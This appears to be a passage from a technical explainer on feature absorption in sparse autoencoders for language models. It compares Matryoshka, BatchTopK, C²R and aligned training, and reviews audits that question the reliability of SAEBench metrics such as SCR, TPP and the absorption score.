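where the two probabilities are how often both features occur and how often the letter feature occurs alone. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. L0 behaves differently. It counts two active latents on "short" until δ reaches 1, and only then drops to one.

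This calculation assumes the word latent's decoder direction can grow longer. With directions fixed at length one, full absorption lowers the total activation on "short" from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1, so training still favours absorption. Jin and colleagues prove the fixed-length case and extend the argument to TopK, where absorption frees one of the *k* active latents to represent something else. The logged L0 stays at *k*, and the benefit of absorption appears as higher explained variance.

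Real features vary in strength, which can make absorption incomplete. In one toy model, Chanin and colleagues slightly varied the strength of the general feature. The general latent then usually fired weakly alongside the specific one, at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and did not fire only when the general feature was weaker than usual.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which several latents divide a general feature between them. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, which together still cover the letter, so splitting often does little harm. Absorption leaves exceptions that someone reading a latent's strongest examples is unlikely to notice. It could also cause a latent that seems to track deceptive behaviour to miss some cases.

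Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and at lower L0. At low L0, first-letter latents rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many instances of the right one, while at high L0 the reverse was true. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces this trade-off with known features.

### Making absorption costly

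The nested groups in Matryoshka SAEs are meant to remove the incentive for absorption. The main SAEs that Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained have 65,536 latents. The smallest group contains the first 2,048, the next contains the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents, and the loss adds up the errors:

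$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here *M* is the set of group sizes and *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. Suppose the letter latent is in the smallest group and the word latent is not. On "short", the smallest group can reconstruct *s* but not *w*, so its squared error is 1. If the letter latent does not fire, the error rises to 2, so the loss now penalizes absorption. The penalty disappears if both latents first appear in the same group, because every reconstruction then includes either both or neither.

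At an L0 of 40 on Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues report:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

Anyone choosing by L0 and explained variance would pick BatchTopK over Matryoshka, despite its far higher absorption rate. Automated interpretability scores were also similar for the two designs. A test on 14 passages probably contains few of the exceptions that absorption creates. Matryoshka training also took about 50% longer.

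### Are the benchmarks at fault?

When reconstruction and benchmark scores conflict, the benchmark may be wrong. Chanin tested this in 2026 by rerunning SAEBench's evaluations with new random seeds, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with the known features of *SynthSAEBench*.

SCR and TPP tracked SAE quality poorly. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, and 11 of 35 trained SAEs beat it on SCR. When SCR removed 500 latents instead of the usual ten, its rank correlation with how well SAEs recovered the true directions was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. For TPP with ten latents removed, the correlation was −0.03. On Gemma, both scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

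SCR and TPP account for two of Matryoshka's five wins. The other three are on sparse probing with one latent, RAVEL and absorption. Sparse probing with one latent is noisy but tracks known features reasonably well. RAVEL's combined score varies much less between reruns, with a standard deviation of about 0.001, but nobody can check it against synthetic features because it needs a real language model. Chanin did not audit the absorption test. The evidence that Matryoshka's latents are better despite worse reconstruction therefore comes mostly from RAVEL and absorption.

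The benchmarks are even less useful for comparing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL's combined score and the one-latent and five-latent versions of a newer sparse probing benchmark, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. On many of the remaining metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed.

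Mean squared error separated SAEs more clearly than any benchmark score. Its low noise makes small differences in reconstruction detectable, but those differences may have little to do with interpretability. A stable ranking can therefore still be wrong. For example, a researcher who used squared error to choose BatchTopK over Matryoshka for finding first-letter features would choose the worse SAE.

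Chanin also damaged one Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. The first shuffled the decoder directions, so each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. The second replaced the weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 the same.

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
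| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire, so they can't reveal a ruined decoder, which would show up immediately in explained variance. The random SAE also shows how high the baseline is on these two tests. Its interpretability score of 0.694 is close to what a judge would get by always answering "no". Such high baselines help explain how SAEs with frozen random parts could come close to trained ones.

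### Does the absorption score over-report?

Researchers have measured absorption in at least two ways. Chanin and colleagues' original method looks for tokens whose first letter a linear classifier can identify but on which none of the main latents for that letter fire. It counts absorption only if one other latent points partly along the letter's direction and affects the model's answer much more than any other latent does. They think this probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where the main latents fire weakly or where several latents absorb the letter together. The method also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another token.

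SAEBench replaces the causal test with a geometric one that works at every layer. It adds up how much each active latent contributes along the letter's direction. If *M* is the total from the main letter latents and *A* the total of positive contributions from others, the score for a token with absorption is

$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

An early version of the score, released by Karvonen and colleagues in December 2024, counted another latent only if it supplied at least 40% of the letter's strength in the activation. The settings in the 2025 paper have no minimum. Suppose the activation has a strength of 10 along the letter's direction, the main latent supplies 8, and 20 other latents supply 0.1 each. Under the 2025 settings, the score is 2 / 10, or 20%, although no other latent has taken over the letter.

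*Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* by Jakub Dvořák (writing as kubadvorak) compared a geometric score with the causal one on a different property, whether a token is capitalised. The geometric score indicated absorption on 12% of tokens in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3% for random directions. The causal score detected none in 727 candidate tokens on Gemma-2-2B and 273 on Gemma-2-9B. The larger model answered the capitalisation question with 91% accuracy, and the causal score did detect absorption of first letters at the same layer, so neither a weak model nor a broken test explains the zeros.

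This is a reason to be cautious about the geometric score, but it doesn't show which score is right. An SAE may spread capitalisation over several latents, and the causal score excludes shared roles by design. The difference from random directions is also small, and kubadvorak had enough data for only one property besides letters. The geometric score in this audit requires a single dominant latent, so it is stricter than SAEBench's and may not over-report by the same amount. An error of around ten percentage points could change the ranking of SAEs with similar scores, but it is much smaller than the gap between 0.05 and 0.49 that Bussmann and colleagues found.

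### What poor scores predict

Very poor reconstruction is still a good reason to reject an SAE. The SAE with random weights did worse than the original on every benchmark in the audit, although their L0 matched. If an SAE reproduces little of the activation, we also can't learn much about the rest from its latents, however clear they look.

Less extreme differences can be informative too. In SAEBench, ReLU SAEs recovered the least loss and did worst of all designs on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. If we leave out SCR and TPP because of Chanin's results, ReLU is still last on absorption and RAVEL. The one clear exception was sparse probing with a single latent, where wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best of all.

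The dead-latent fraction helped correct an early SAEBench result. In the first release, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues switched to a newer training recipe, ReLU had the most absorption of any design. They believe the earlier ReLU SAEs had looked good because so many of their latents were dead. Dead latents can't absorb anything, so an SAE can do well on this test partly by failing to learn specific features.

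### Methods from 2026 that report both kinds of score

Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, reduces absorption without the loss of reconstruction seen in Matryoshka SAEs. For each latent, the code finds the other latent with the most similar decoder direction. It then penalises the pair according to how similar their directions are and how active both latents are across the batch. Orthogonal latents incur no penalty, but a word latent that has absorbed "starts with S" is penalised because its direction points partly along the letter latent's.

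On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK SAEs with this penalty had less absorption than ordinary ones, while scores for loss recovered, RAVEL and automated interpretability stayed about the same or improved. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption. Jin and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that left reconstruction intact, and doubling it began to do harm. Up to that strength, the penalty reduced absorption without worsening reconstruction, so the usual training curves would not have shown that the latents had changed.

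Brzozowski and Chung's aligned training improves the training metrics more directly. It forces the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. Brzozowski and Chung report higher explained variance and loss recovered than with standard training, and almost no dead latents, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. On SCR, aligned training did better than standard training at every L0 on Pythia-160M, but slightly worse on Gemma-2-2B at L0 values of about 110 or below. Since SCR is one of the two tests Chanin advises against, neither result is strong evidence about the latents.

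Brzozowski and Chung also found that latents in standard SAEs with a higher inner product tended to have better automated interpretability scores, but the correlation was only 0.32. An inner product of 1 also does not rule out absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the letter latent and the word latent have an inner product of exactly 1 at every degree of absorption, including when the letter latent does not fire at all on "short".
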